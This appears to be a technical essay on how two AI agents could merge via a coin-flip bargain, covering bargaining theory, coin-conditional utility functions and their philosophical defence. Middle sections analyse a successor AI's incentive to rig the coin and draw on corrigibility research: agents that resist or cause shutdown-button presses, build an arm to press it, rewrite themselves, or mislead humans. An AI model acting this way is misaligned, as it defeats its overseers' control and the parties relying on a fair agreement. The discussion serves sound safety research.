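The rule "maximise the sum, then U₁" does pick (1, 1). Maximising the sum leaves only the straight part, where (1, 1) is the best point for the first agent.

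Such an objective is lexicographic, meaning it ranks options as a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. It violates the continuity axiom, so it is not a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. For example, the successor prefers (1, 1) to (0, 2), because the sums tie and U₁ decides, and it prefers (0, 2) to (0, 0), because the sum is higher. Continuity requires some mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0) to be as good as (0, 2). But any mixture with a chance of (0, 0) has an expected sum below 2, so the successor ranks it below (0, 2). Without that chance, the mixture is (1, 1), which the successor ranks above (0, 2).

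The objective does satisfy independence. Mixing the same third lottery into two options in equal proportion scales the difference between their sums and the difference between their U₁ values by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A lexicographic successor, like an ordinary one, therefore can't rank a coin flip above both of its results.

The economics paper *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies this construction for any finite number of agents and any closed set of reachable utilities without dents. It proves that a point is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives a finite series of rounds. In each round, a planner maximises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities over the points that survived the previous round. No weight can be negative, and in the last round every weight must be positive. The planner never needs more rounds than there are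 agents. If the reachable set is a polyhedron, one round with positive weights is enough, which agrees with the reply to cousin_it.

The published version of *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also describes the same points with a single weighted sum whose weights can be hyperreal. Hyperreal numbers include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. For the frontier above, let the first agent's weight be 1 + ε and the second's be 1, where ε is infinitesimal. The extra ε favours (1, 1) over the rest of the straight part. Moving from (1, 1) to a point on the curve gains εt but loses t², which is larger for any ordinary t. The resulting ranking meets the standard axioms for a weighted sum, except continuity, which has to be weakened.

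Real agents would lose very little on this frontier by leaving out the tie-breaking step. A weight of 0.501 gives them (1.002, 0.998), which is close to (1, 1). The lexicographic rule may be the riskier design, because its tie-breaker acts only when two sums are exactly equal. If a small error in the successor's code lowered the first agent's weight to 0.499, the successor would choose (0, 2) and the first agent would get nothing. A weight of 0.501 leaves a small margin for such errors.

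Approximation is less safe with more than two agents. Che and colleagues discussed a 1953 theorem that every Pareto optimal point is the limit of points that maximise sums with positive weights. The converse, that every such limit is Pareto optimal, holds for two agents but not for three. With three, the maximising points can approach a point that some other option improves on for at least one agent without making the others worse off.

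Tie-breaking has a more practical use when a weight is zero. If the coin lands on heads, the successor cares only about clips. If 60% of the universe is enough for it, it has no reason to do anything useful with the remaining 40%. This doesn't matter in the running example, because 40% is worthless to the staple agent. But if the staple agent placed even a small value on 40%, a successor told to maximise clips first and staples second would give the staple agent something without making the clip agent worse off.

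The coin is still needed because the last round of Che and colleagues' procedure can end in a tie among many points. In the running example, a weight of 0.94/1.89 leaves the whole edge tied, and breaking the tie in favour of either agent gives that agent everything. To get a point in the middle of the edge, the agents have to randomise.

### Which odds will both agents accept?

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it comes up clips with probability p, the clip agent gets 0.95p and the staple agent gets 0.94(1−p). The clip agent refuses unless 0.95p is at least 0.4, so p must be at least 0.421. The staple agent refuses unless 0.94(1−p) is at least 0.4, so p can't be more than 0.574. Both accept any value of p in between.

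Now suppose the clip agent is stronger and would win a war with probability 0.6, while the staple agent would win with probability 0.2. The clip agent then insists on a p of at least 0.632, and the staple agent accepts any p up to 0.787. The clip agent would now reject a fair coin, because it would get 0.475 from the flip, less than it expects from fighting.

Sometimes no odds work. If each agent would win a war with probability 0.48, the clip agent needs a p of at least 0.505 and the staple agent needs a p of at most 0.489. War would ruin both of them with probability only 0.04, but the successor fails with probability 0.05 or 0.06, so merging destroys more than it saves. In general, with d₁ and d₂ for the two agents' expected utilities from war, acceptable odds exist only if

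d₁/0.95 + d₂/0.94 ≤ 1

Roughly, a war has to be more likely to ruin both agents than the successor is to fail.

### Choosing odds within the range

Both agents would rather merge at any p between 0.421 and 0.574 than fight, but the clip agent wants a p near the top of the range and the staple agent wants one near the bottom. Bargaining theory offers several rules for choosing. The best known is the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the reachable point that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point:

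(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

For the clip agent and the staple agent, the product of their gains is (0.95p − 0.4)(0.94(1−p) − 0.4). It is zero at both ends of the acceptable range, where one agent gains nothing. It is quadratic in p, so it is largest halfway between those ends, at p of about 0.498. The clip agent then gets about 0.473 and the staple agent about 0.472. The odds slightly favour staples to compensate for staples being harder to make.

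Nash derived the solution from four requirements. The result must be Pareto optimal. It must not depend on the units or zero points of the agents' utilities. It must treat the agents alike if their positions are symmetrical. And it must stay the same if the agents lose options they would not have chosen.

Because of the second requirement, the agents can find the solution without the common unit that a weighted sum needs. Doubling the clip agent's utilities doubles every product, so the same p still gives the largest one.

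The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published an alternative in 1975. Their solution picks the Pareto optimal point at which both agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gains. An agent's largest possible gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. In the running example, this is 0.146 for the clip agent and 0.144 for the staple agent. At a p of about 0.498, each gets half of its maximum, so the two solutions pick the same point, as they always do when the agents bargain along a straight line like this one.

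Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution give different points on the frontier that changes from flat to curved. Suppose both agents get 0 if they don't merge. The product xy is then largest at (1, 1), so Nash's solution is the point that needs a tie-breaker. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution depends on the most each agent could get, which is about 1.618 for the first and 2 for the second. It is the point on the frontier where the agents' payoffs have the same ratio as these maximums, about (0.894, 1.106).

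To reach that point, the agents could use all of cousin_it's tools. With probability 0.894, they build a successor that maximises the sum and breaks ties in favour of U₁, which gives them (1, 1). Otherwise, they build one that gives slightly more weight to U₂, which gives them (0, 2).

If the agents then lost every option beyond x = 1, Nash's solution would stay at (1, 1), as his fourth requirement implies. Kalai and Smorodinsky's would move to (0.667, 1.333), because the first agent's best possible result would drop from 1.618 to 1. Some people find it natural that an agent should get less when its best possible result gets worse, but others object that neither solution would have selected the lost options.

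### Do the weights come before the decision or after it?

On a curved frontier, agents can turn a bargain into a weighted sum. If two agents have square-root utility, and the clip agent would again win a war with probability 0.6 and the staple agent with 0.2, Nash's solution gives the clip agent about 69% of the universe. A successor with a weight of about 0.60 on clips would choose the same split. But the agents have to work out the split before they can find that weight.

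Dai made this objection in the discussion below *A fungibility theorem*. Suppose the agents compute the frontier, find the solution, work out the slope there, convert the slope into weights and give the weights to an AI. The AI then repeats the calculation and arrives at the solution the agents already found. Dai asked why the agents shouldn't instead give the AI both utility functions and have it apply the bargaining rule directly. The reply was that the theorem shows only that agents *can* express their choice as a weighted sum, and they may not need to.

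When the clip agent and the staple agent merge, the conversion also loses the result of the bargain. The frontier has the same slope everywhere, so every p from 0.421 to 0.574 gives the same weight, 0.94/1.89. The odds can't be recovered from that weight, so they have to be specified by the coin.

More generally, Dai distinguished a single decision from a decision procedure, which takes a set of available options and selects one. Even if the procedure always selects a Pareto optimal option, the weights that justify the selection may change from one set to the next. In that case no single weighted sum reproduces the procedure.

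A variation on the square-root agents shows how this happens. Suppose that war would leave both agents with nothing, and that each agent's utility is the square root of the amount of its item, scaled so that a whole universe of it is initially worth 1. Nash's solution is an even split, which gives each agent 0.707 and corresponds to a weight of 1/2 on clips. Now suppose that each staple needs four times as much material. Half the universe then yields a quarter as many staples as before, so it is worth 0.354 to the staple agent. Nash's solution is still an even split, but the weight on clips that selects it falls to 1/3.

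Nisan accepted the distinction and replied that agents with a prior over the situations they may face can bargain over a plan for all of them at once. Suppose the square-root agents merge before they know which kind of staples they will have to make, and each kind is equally likely. They can compare two plans:

| Plan | Clip agent's average | Staple agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Split the universe evenly in either case | 0.707 | 0.530 |
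| Maximise a weighted sum with a weight of 3/7 on clips | 0.716 | 0.539 |

Both agents prefer the fixed weight to one that changes with the situation, because the fixed weight gives the staple agent more material when it can do more with it. The staple agent gets 64% of the universe if staples are easy to make and about 31% if they are hard to make. If the agents apply Nash's solution to the whole plan, the resulting weight is very close to 3/7.

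Dai replied that the weight now depends on the prior. It is 1/2 if the agents are sure staples will be cheap, 1/3 if they are sure staples will be expensive, and about 3/7 if they think the two are equally likely. So the bargaining procedure still can't be reduced to one set of weights that works for every prior. Nisan agreed that an agent whose policy happens to maximise some function doesn't have to decide by calculating that function's expected values.

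Both positions are sound. Nisan's argument gives agents a good reason to settle on one plan early if they share a prior and can bind themselves to what they decide. Dai's argument shows that the weight in the plan doesn't measure how much each agent matters, because it also reflects what the agents believed and which options they expected to have.

Another commenter in the same discussion gave an example in which a new option changes the agents' bargaining positions. Two people pool their money for one ticket in a lottery with animals as prizes. Without a ticket, the first person has a utility of 0.635 and the second has 1.

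| Ticket | First person's utility | Second person's utility | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.0060 |
| c | 0.64 | 1.86 | 0.0043 |

If they have to buy one of these tickets outright, Nash's solution is b, although c would be far better for the second person and only slightly worse for the first. The first person gains so little from either ticket that the threat to walk away is credible. If they can spin a wheel to decide, Nash's solution is b with probability 0.57 and c otherwise. Then the lottery adds a ticket with a good chance of an ibis, which the first person badly wants. The first person would now lose too much by walking away, so that bargaining advantage disappears.

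The example suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the agents should set the merger coin's odds for the options they expect to have, and should expect to disagree about the odds again if a new option appears before the handover.

### Threats and fairness

Both bargaining solutions start from the disagreement point, so each agent has a reason to make disagreement worse for the other. Suppose the clip agent builds a weapon that lowers the staple agent's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance that both lose by 0.2, leaving the clip agent's own chance of winning unchanged.

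| Chance of winning a war (clips, staples) | Acceptable chance of clips | Nash solution | Clip agent gets | Staple agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.421 to 0.574 | 0.498 | 0.473 | 0.472 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.421 to 0.787 | 0.604 | 0.574 | 0.372 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.632 to 0.787 | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.273 |

The clip agent never uses the weapon, but its expected utility from the merger rises by about 0.1. The staple agent now gets 0.372, less than it would have got from a war before the weapon existed. The staple agent can build a weapon too, and if both do so before bargaining, they may waste much of what the merger was meant to save.

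The agents could agree to exclude such threats and bargain from some other disagreement point, such as what each can guarantee itself no matter what the other does. But then they have to agree on which actions count as threats. cousin_it considered drawing the line between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem, harder than getting two AIs to keep an agreement.

Even with a settled disagreement point, the halfway odds depend on an assumption of symmetry. In a generalised form of Nash's solution, each gain is raised to a power that stands for that agent's bargaining strength:

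(u₁ − d₁)^ψ (u₂ − d₂)^(1−ψ)

ψ is 1/2 when the agents are equally strong. In the running example, the solution lies a fraction ψ of the way from the bottom of the acceptable range to the top, so a ψ of 0.7 gives a p of about 0.528. Any odds strictly inside the range are the solution for some ψ, so the formula gives definite odds only after the agents have agreed on how strong each of them is. Che and colleagues proved a broader result: if every Pareto optimal point is better for all the agents than disagreement, each of those points is the outcome of some series of generalised Nash bargains.

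People often settle such questions by appealing to fairness. The forum essay *Conceptual problems with utility functions* uses the example of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many divisions are Pareto optimal, and the payoffs alone don't determine which to choose. The essay argues that people choose using values that the payoffs leave out, and concludes that a utility function can't capture everything an agent uses to decide.

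A commenter answered that if an agent values fairness, we can include fairness in its utility function. The commenter thought the difficulty was that each player's best strategy depends on the other's. That seems the better explanation for the clip agent and the staple agent, whose utility functions are complete and don't include fairness. Each accepts a fair coin because it prefers the flip to war, but would prefer a coin biased in its own favour.

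The agents have a strong incentive to settle, since each loses about 0.07 if they fight when both could have accepted the same odds. They could even let chance settle the odds, though they would first have to agree that the draw should be fair. Within the range acceptable to both, the clip agent prefers a 0.574 probability of clips and the staple agent prefers 0.421. A fair draw between these values gives clips an overall probability of 0.498, the same as Nash's solution.

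## Can the result of the coin be written into a single utility function?

If the agents build the successor before they toss the coin, its objective has to cover both results. The most direct way is to mention the coin in the objective. Call everything that happens from the merger onwards, including the toss, a history. The coin-conditional utility function assigns a number to each history h:

- U(h) = U₁(h) if the coin shows heads in h
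- U(h) = U₂(h) if the coin shows tails in h

A universe with enough clips is therefore worth 1 after heads and 0 after tails, and these values are reversed for a universe with enough staples. The function must also assign a value to histories in which nobody tosses the coin, and that value can be 0.

To find the expected utility of a plan, sort the histories it could lead to by the result of the toss, and average within each group:

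E[U] = P(heads)·E[U₁ | heads] + P(tails)·E[U₂ | tails]

Here E[U₁ | heads] is the clip agent's average utility over the histories in which the coin lands heads. A successor that follows a fair coin scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.945.

The function ½U₁ + ½U₂ averages both agents' utilities whichever way the coin lands. It assigns ½ to any universe with enough of either item, so the result of the toss doesn't affect its value. The formula is therefore not the expectation of this function, although it looks like it.

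| Plan | Score on U | Score on ½U₁ + ½U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clips on heads, staples on tails | 0.945 | 0.4725 |
| Clips either way | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Staples either way | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Staples on heads, clips on tails | 0 | 0.4725 |

A successor that maximises the average makes clips regardless of the coin, while one that maximises U prefers following the coin by a wide margin. It would still follow the coin if its chance of success with staples were 0.941 or 0.90, whereas under the weighted sum, following the coin was optimal only at an exact tie.

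Following the coin scores higher than making clips either way or staples either way. This differs from the similar-looking preference that Dai showed no utility function can have, because the outcomes now include the coin's result. Suppose for simplicity that the successor never fails. Clips after heads and staples after tails are then worth 1 each, so following the coin, which is an even lottery between them, is also worth 1. Making clips either way is a lottery between clips after heads, worth 1, and clips after tails, worth 0. No lottery scores higher than all of its outcomes. The successor ranks lotteries over these outcomes by expected utility, so it meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

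Writing the coin's result into the utility function gets around Harsanyi's theorem by violating one of its premises. Neither the clip agent nor the staple agent cares whether clips come after heads or after tails. Harsanyi's observer would have to be indifferent too, but the successor scores one history 1 and the other 0, so its utility function is not a weighted sum of theirs.

### The successor's stake in the coin

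The expectation formula takes P(heads) as given, but a successor that can influence the toss will choose that probability along with everything else. If heads has probability p, the successor's expected score is 0.95p + 0.94(1−p) = 0.94 + 0.01p. That is 0.945 for a fair coin and 0.95 for a coin rigged to land heads, so the successor prefers to rig the coin.

The gain is only 0.005, but the successor has no reason to pass it up. It would rig the coin even if doing so lowered its chance of making clips from 0.95 to 0.946. The staple agent can work out in advance that a difference of one percentage point would again lead to a rigged coin, which would give it 0, so it refuses to merge.

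The incentive also depends on the scale of each agent's utilities, which is arbitrary. Multiplying all of the staple agent's utilities by ten changes none of its preferences, but a fair coin now yields 0.475 + 4.7 = 5.175, a coin fixed on heads still yields 0.95, and a coin fixed on tails yields 9.4. The successor now rigs the coin for tails instead of heads, and would do so even if rigging it lowered the chance of making staples from 0.94 to 0.52, so this time the clip agent refuses.

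AI safety researchers met the same problem when they tried to design an agent that accepts being switched off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an agent that acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It has its normal utility function if they don't press the button and one that rewards shutting down if they do. The paper proves that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high. An agent that couldn't reach the button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

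Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) gave a more everyday example in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. A robot at a concert decides who gets a wristband for over-18s, and later serves drinks. It gains a point for each drink served to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink served to someone without one. Humans check 1% of the attendees, and the robot loses a point if it got the wristband wrong. Half of the attendees are adults. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, its expected score is about 0.50 points per attendee. If it gives everyone a wristband, its expected score is 0.99. The wristband corresponds to the coin, and the robot controls it.

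Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. They define a "compound reward" only for such events, and it has the same form as the coin-conditional function.

### Preparing before the toss

Suppose nobody can rig the coin, but the successor has time to prepare before the toss. It can build one of two machines. A clip machine would raise its chance of success with clips from 0.95 to 0.97, and a staple machine would raise its chance with staples from 0.94 to 0.97. Each machine is useful only if the coin selects the matching goal.

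| Machine | Gain in expected utility | Gain if the clip agent's utilities are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Clip machine | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Staple machine | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The successor builds either the staple machine or the clip machine, depending on the toss. The scale of the utility functions matters only while both results are still possible. After the toss, the doubling makes no difference, because only one agent's utility function counts and the same actions maximise it in any units.

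The forum post *Utility vs Probability* explains why. To compare two actions α and ω, an agent adds up two differences, each weighted by the probability of its branch:

P(heads)·(u(α | heads) − u(ω | heads)) + P(tails)·(u(α | tails) − u(ω | tails))

Doubling the utilities in the heads branch has the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds of heads. If the clip agent's utilities are doubled, the successor prepares as if heads had a probability of 2/3, although it still believes the coin is fair. Adding a constant to every utility in one branch has no effect here, because the constant cancels when the successor compares its options. It does have an effect if the successor can change the probability of heads.

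So the two agents have to agree on an exchange rate between their utilities after all. Each prefers the machine for its own item. The clip machine gives the clip agent 0.485 and the staple agent 0.47, while the staple machine gives them 0.475 and 0.485. As long as the successor makes clips only after heads and staples only after tails, its expected utility is a weighted sum of the two agents' expected utilities, with the scales as weights.

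This dispute is much smaller than the one over the original weighted sum, where the weight determined which agent got the universe. Here both agents keep most of what the coin gives them unless their utility scales are very unequal. If the successor could make clips certain by ruining every chance of staples, it would do so only if the clip agent's utilities were weighted about nineteen times as heavily as the staple agent's.

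### Removing the stake

The simplest fix is to go back to tossing the coin before building the successor. The successor then can't change the result and can devote all its preparation to one item. The original agents still have a reason to cheat, and a much stronger one, since a coin rigged to land heads would raise the clip agent's expected utility from 0.475 to 0.95. But they want opposite results, so each has a reason to watch the other. An early toss isn't possible if the agents have to combine their resources before they can get a coin they both trust.

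The agents could instead assign a utility of 0 to every history in which the successor interferes with the coin. Soares and colleagues distrusted such penalties. The successor would still gain from any method of influencing the toss that the definition of "interfere" missed, so it would have a reason to look for one. The researchers thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

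A less crude repair makes the two results equally attractive by subtracting from each branch the best expected utility the successor can attain there, which is 0.95 after heads and 0.94 after tails. Adding 0.01 to every history with tails has the same effect. Any loss of utility from rigging the coin, however small, is then enough to deter the successor.

This works only while the estimates hold. If the successor learns before the toss that its chance with staples is 0.90, tails is worth 0.91 and heads 0.95, and it has a reason to rig the coin again. *Utility vs Probability* points out that a bet can also make the successor prefer one side. If someone bets on heads and will use the winnings against the successor, the successor will prefer tails.

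The chance to prepare causes a deeper difficulty. Suppose the successor can build one of the two machines and also rig the coin, and let c be the constant added after tails. It has these options, among others:

- build the clip machine and fix the coin on heads: 0.97
- build the staple machine and fix the coin on tails: 0.97 + c
- build the staple machine and leave the coin alone: 0.96 + c/2

Leaving the coin alone is at least as good as fixing it on heads only if c is 0.02 or more, and at least as good as fixing it on tails only if c is −0.02 or less, so no constant satisfies both conditions. Building the clip machine and leaving the coin alone does no better. Knowing the result in advance is valuable because the agent can prepare for it, and rigging the coin is one way to know it.

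### Corrections that follow the successor's actions

A correction could instead depend on what the successor does. Stuart Armstrong used this idea in utility indifference, his proposal for the shutdown problem. His correction is the best expected utility attainable under one function minus the best attainable under the other. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* describes the proposal as the first technical one for any part of the corrigibility problem.

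In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that takes an action a before the toss would receive this bonus after tails:

f(a) = E[U₁ | heads; a] − E[U₂ | tails; a]

After tails, the successor's expected utility is E[U₂ | tails; a] + f(a), which equals E[U₁ | heads; a]. Its expected utility after heads is the same, so it gains nothing by making either result more likely.

But the staple agent's utility has cancelled out. Before the toss, the successor behaves like an agent that cares only about clips and is sure the coin will land heads. It would build a machine that raised its chance of success with clips from 0.95 to 0.951 and lowered its chance of success with staples from 0.94 to 0. If the coin then landed tails, it would try to make staples and fail. The corrected function removes the incentive to rig the coin but doesn't protect the staple agent from bad preparation.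 Soares and colleagues gave an example of this problem in which an agent that writes software for heavy machinery won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

The agents might try to avoid this by having the successor judge its plans by the current correction and recalculate it later. As Arbital explains, the successor would then expect its later self to use a different correction, so it would disagree with its own future decisions. This would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

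Treating the two goals alike doesn't help if the agents subtract each branch's current best value. The successor then expects 0 after either result, whatever it does before the toss. It has no reason to rig the coin, but also no reason to build either machine or to avoid wrecking both.

Arbital also considers fixing the weights of the two branches, whatever their real probabilities. For a fair coin, the successor would maximise

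½E[U₁ | heads; a] + ½E[U₂ | tails; a]

This objective leads the successor to prepare for both goals, and making heads more likely does not in itself raise the score. But the successor can exploit the fact that each average covers only the histories with one result of the coin. Suppose a disaster that would ruin both items has a 0.9 probability of striking just before the toss. If the successor leaves the coin alone, it scores 0.0945. If it arranges for heads whenever the disaster doesn't strike and tails whenever it does, every history with heads is free of the disaster, and the score rises to 0.475. The disaster is as likely as before, and the staple agent now gets nothing.

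Soares and colleagues found the same flaw in their indifferent agent. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a separate coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can raise its expected utility from 5 to 10 by building a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, because it counts only the histories in which the button is not pressed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reproduced this in simulation. An agent with this kind of correction always took the gamble after building the arm, even at unfavourable odds.

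The most promising repair for a merger is Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion to reward an agent according to what would have happened if it had followed some default policy. Here the default is to leave the coin alone, so the successor's utility function is U₁ if the untouched coin would have shown heads and U₂ if it would have shown tails. Rigging the coin can hide what it would have shown but can't change it. A successor that fixed the coin on heads and lost all trace of the true result would have to guess, and would score at most 0.475, compared with 0.945 if it protected the coin.

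Their definition calculates the result of the toss under the default policy, starting from the initial state of the world. If the toss is still random at that point, the untouched coin has a 1/2 chance of heads in every history, and the successor's objective becomes ½U₁ + ½U₂, which leads it to make clips. To avoid this, the result has to exist before the successor does. The agents could toss the coin, seal the result in an envelope unread, and refer to the contents of the envelope in the successor's objective. The successor would then have good reason to keep the envelope safe and to open it before preparing anything. If it couldn't open the envelope immediately, how it prepared would again depend on the scale of the two utility functions.

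Merging the clip agent and the staple agent by coin flip avoids one difficulty of the shutdown problem, in which a person decides whether to press the button and the agent can mislead that person. *Human Control* (2023) reports that a related method, causal indifference, gives an agent a reason to be ready for a shutdown instruction but no reason to inform the human properly. The merger doesn't have this problem, because a coin has no beliefs to distort.

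### Helping the loser at no cost

None of these repairs gives the successor a reason to use the 40% of the universe that the winning side doesn't need. Suppose each agent also assigns utility 0.2 to a universe in which its item makes up at least 40% but less than 60%. If the successor filled the remainder with the losing side's item whenever it succeeded with the main item, the clip agent's expected utility would rise from 0.475 to 0.569 and the staple agent's from 0.47 to 0.565. A plain coin-conditional function is therefore not Pareto optimal for these agents. Tossing the coin early doesn't help, since a successor built with U₁ alone wastes just as much.

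The forum post *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* describes a similar situation without a merger. A computer scientist tosses a coin to decide whether to start an AI with human values or a paperclip maximiser. The AI with human values is started, later learns about the toss, and has to consider whether it owes the paperclip maximiser anything. Agents that merge can settle this question beforehand by writing the answer into their successor's objective.

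A tie-breaker in favour of the losing side would do this, but only where the help takes nothing from the winning side. A small weight on the losing side's utility is more practical. The successor could maximise U₁ + 0.01U₂ after heads and U₂ + 0.01U₁ after tails. This is still an ordinary utility function over histories, and the successor would accept a reduction of up to about 0.002 in its chance of succeeding with clips to make the staples. The gap between heads and tails stays at about 0.01, so the agents still need some other way to protect the coin.

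### Does the coin belong in the outcome?

Writing the coin's result into a single utility function requires treating the coin as part of the outcome. One objection is that if an outcome can include how it came about, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that assigns 1 to the histories in which the agent acts exactly as it actually does and 0 to all others. The agent maximises this function even if it acts at random or works against itself. We then can't infer anything about how an agent behaves from the fact that it has a utility function.

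An example in the discussion below *A fungibility theorem* involves someone who has one piece of candy left and would rather toss a coin between Alice and Bob than give it to either directly. No utility function can represent that preference if the only outcomes are "Alice gets it" and "Bob gets it". A commenter answered that the outcomes should be whole histories. An ordinary utility function can then represent the preference by giving "Alice gets the candy because she won a coin toss" a higher value than "Alice gets the candy because I picked her", and likewise for Bob.

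Another commenter doubted that Nisan meant histories to include such things, since the theorem needs a source of randomness that the agents don't value, and asked Nisan to confirm. The reply, apparently from Nisan, suggested treating the agent and a single fair coin as outside the world that the agent values. The agent then can't have preferences about how it decides.

The clip agent and the staple agent follow this rule because neither cares how the coin lands, but the successor breaks it. If the coin isn't counted as part of the world, a universe of clips is the same outcome after heads as after tails, and the successor can't assign it a utility of both 1 and 0. The tampering problem gives a practical reason for the rule, since an objective that can't refer to the coin can't rank heads above tails.

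Philosophers have debated the same question in cases without coins or AI. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses a man called Maurice, and *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs the case. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. But he can reply that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and not when he could have gone to Rome. If the two ways of staying at home count as different options, the preferences are no longer circular.

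Broome worried that this defence is always available. If we can describe each option by what the person turned down, no set of choices ever violates transitivity. Nor would any choices violate the independence axiom, because "clips from a coin toss" and "clips for certain" could always count as different outcomes.

Broome proposed two ways to limit the move. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction between outcomes, but require indifference where nothing justifies a preference. Both need a standard for which preferences are reasonable. Broome concluded that this defeats the moderate Humean view, on which any consistent preferences are acceptable.

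Mamou disagrees. He argues that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already contains everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't determine whether that description is legitimate. Leonard Savage, for instance, required the states in a decision problem to describe everything relevant. Mamou concludes that addressing the worry about emptiness requires a separate theory of how agents represent their choices, and that the worry doesn't refute the moderate Humean view.

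Mamou also rejects a test proposed by the philosopher James Dreier. Dreier would accept Maurice's defence if Maurice, asked to imagine the choice, would rather stay at home *when the alternative was Rome* than go mountaineering. Mamou answers with a woman who makes the same three choices, but does so because she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She may always prefer mountaineering to staying at home, and so fail the test, yet her choices seem no less reasonable than Maurice's.

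By Broome's standard, the successor needs a reason to value clips after heads more than clips after tails. The original agents' agreement provides one, because the staple agent gave up its resources on the understanding that tails would mean staples. If keeping an agreement is a good reason for a preference, as most people would accept, the distinction is legitimate. Clips and staples themselves provide no such reason, since both original agents are indifferent between clips after heads and clips after tails.

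But that reason applies only to a fair toss. A successor that rigs the coin and then makes clips hasn't kept the agreement, yet the plain coin-conditional function still scores the result 1. The version that refers to the sealed envelope doesn't have this flaw, so it has both a better philosophical defence and better incentives.

Mamou's approach is also easier to apply to a machine than to Maurice. We have to guess what matters to Maurice from his choices and explanations, and he may have invented the distinction afterwards to excuse his choices. The two agents, however, write the successor's objective before it acts, and both can inspect it. That objective permits only one of the four plans for responding to the coin. Fixing the function in advance greatly weakens the charge of emptiness, which is strong against someone who redescribes outcomes to fit whatever an agent did.

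### Selecting a goal and valuing a toss

The person in the candy example values the toss itself, perhaps because it treats Alice and Bob fairly. The coin-conditional successor, by contrast, uses the result only to tell which of two goals it has, so it would do just as well if the coin had been tossed long before anyone built it.

A successor that valued tossing coins wouldn't carry out the agents' bargain. Suppose it assigned utility 1 to any history in which it tossed a coin and then made enough of either item, and 0.9 to any in which it did so without a toss. It would toss the coin, ignore the result and make clips, because clips succeed slightly more often, and the staple agent would get nothing. To protect both agents, the objective has to specify which item to make for each result.

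The two kinds of objective also lead to different attitudes to cheating. Someone who tosses a coin to be fair to Alice and Bob defeats the purpose by rigging it. A successor with the plain coin-conditional function loses nothing by rigging the coin and may gain, because it doesn't value fairness or an even chance for each agent. To value the even chance itself, whichever device produced it, an agent would need an objective that ranks lotteries and not just the histories they lead to.

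## What if the merged agent prefers the coin flip to either of its results?

The simplest objective of this kind multiplies the two agents' expected utilities. A successor with this objective gives each lottery L the score

W(L) = E[U₁] · E[U₂]

and picks the lottery that scores highest. A zero for either agent makes the whole product zero, so the successor can't score well by abandoning one of them.

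| Option | Clip agent | Staple agent | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue clips | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue staples | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| War | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Fair coin flip | 0.475 | 0.47 | 0.223 |

If the coin selects clips with probability p, the score is 0.95p × 0.94(1−p), or 0.893p(1−p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The fair flip is therefore the single best option, whereas under the weighted sum it could at best tie with every other bias. It remains best if the successor's chance of success with staples is 0.941, or even 0.7, because that changes only the number in front of p(1−p) and the flip still scores higher than war.

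The product also avoids some problems of the coin-conditional function. A successor that fixed the coin on heads would cut its score from 0.223 to 0, so it has good reason to keep the coin fair. If it can build one machine before the toss, the staple machine scores 0.230 and the clip machine 0.228. Doubling the clip agent's utilities would double both scores and leave their order unchanged, so the agents don't need an exchange rate between their utilities. And if the losing side placed any value on the leftover 40% of the universe, the successor would use it for that side's item, since this raises one factor without lowering the other.

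### No utility function on outcomes gives this ranking

The expected utility of a coin flip is an average of the expected utilities of its two results, so no utility function on outcomes can rank the flip above both. W ranks the fair flip above both, since the flip scores 0.223 while pursuing clips and pursuing staples each score 0.

Taking the logarithm of W does not turn it into an expected utility. The result, ln E[U₁] + ln E[U₂], ranks lotteries in the same order as W, but the logarithm is applied after averaging. If we took the logarithm first, every outcome would score minus infinity, because every outcome leaves at least one agent with 0. Multiplying the utilities before averaging fails for the same reason. U₁ · U₂ is a valid utility function on outcomes, but it is 0 for clips, for staples and for neither.

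W breaks the independence axiom. Pursuing clips and pursuing staples both score 0, so the successor is indifferent between them. Independence requires that they stay tied when each is mixed with a half chance of pursuing clips. The first mixture is just pursuing clips, which scores 0, but the second is the fair coin flip, which scores 0.223, so the successor strictly prefers the second.

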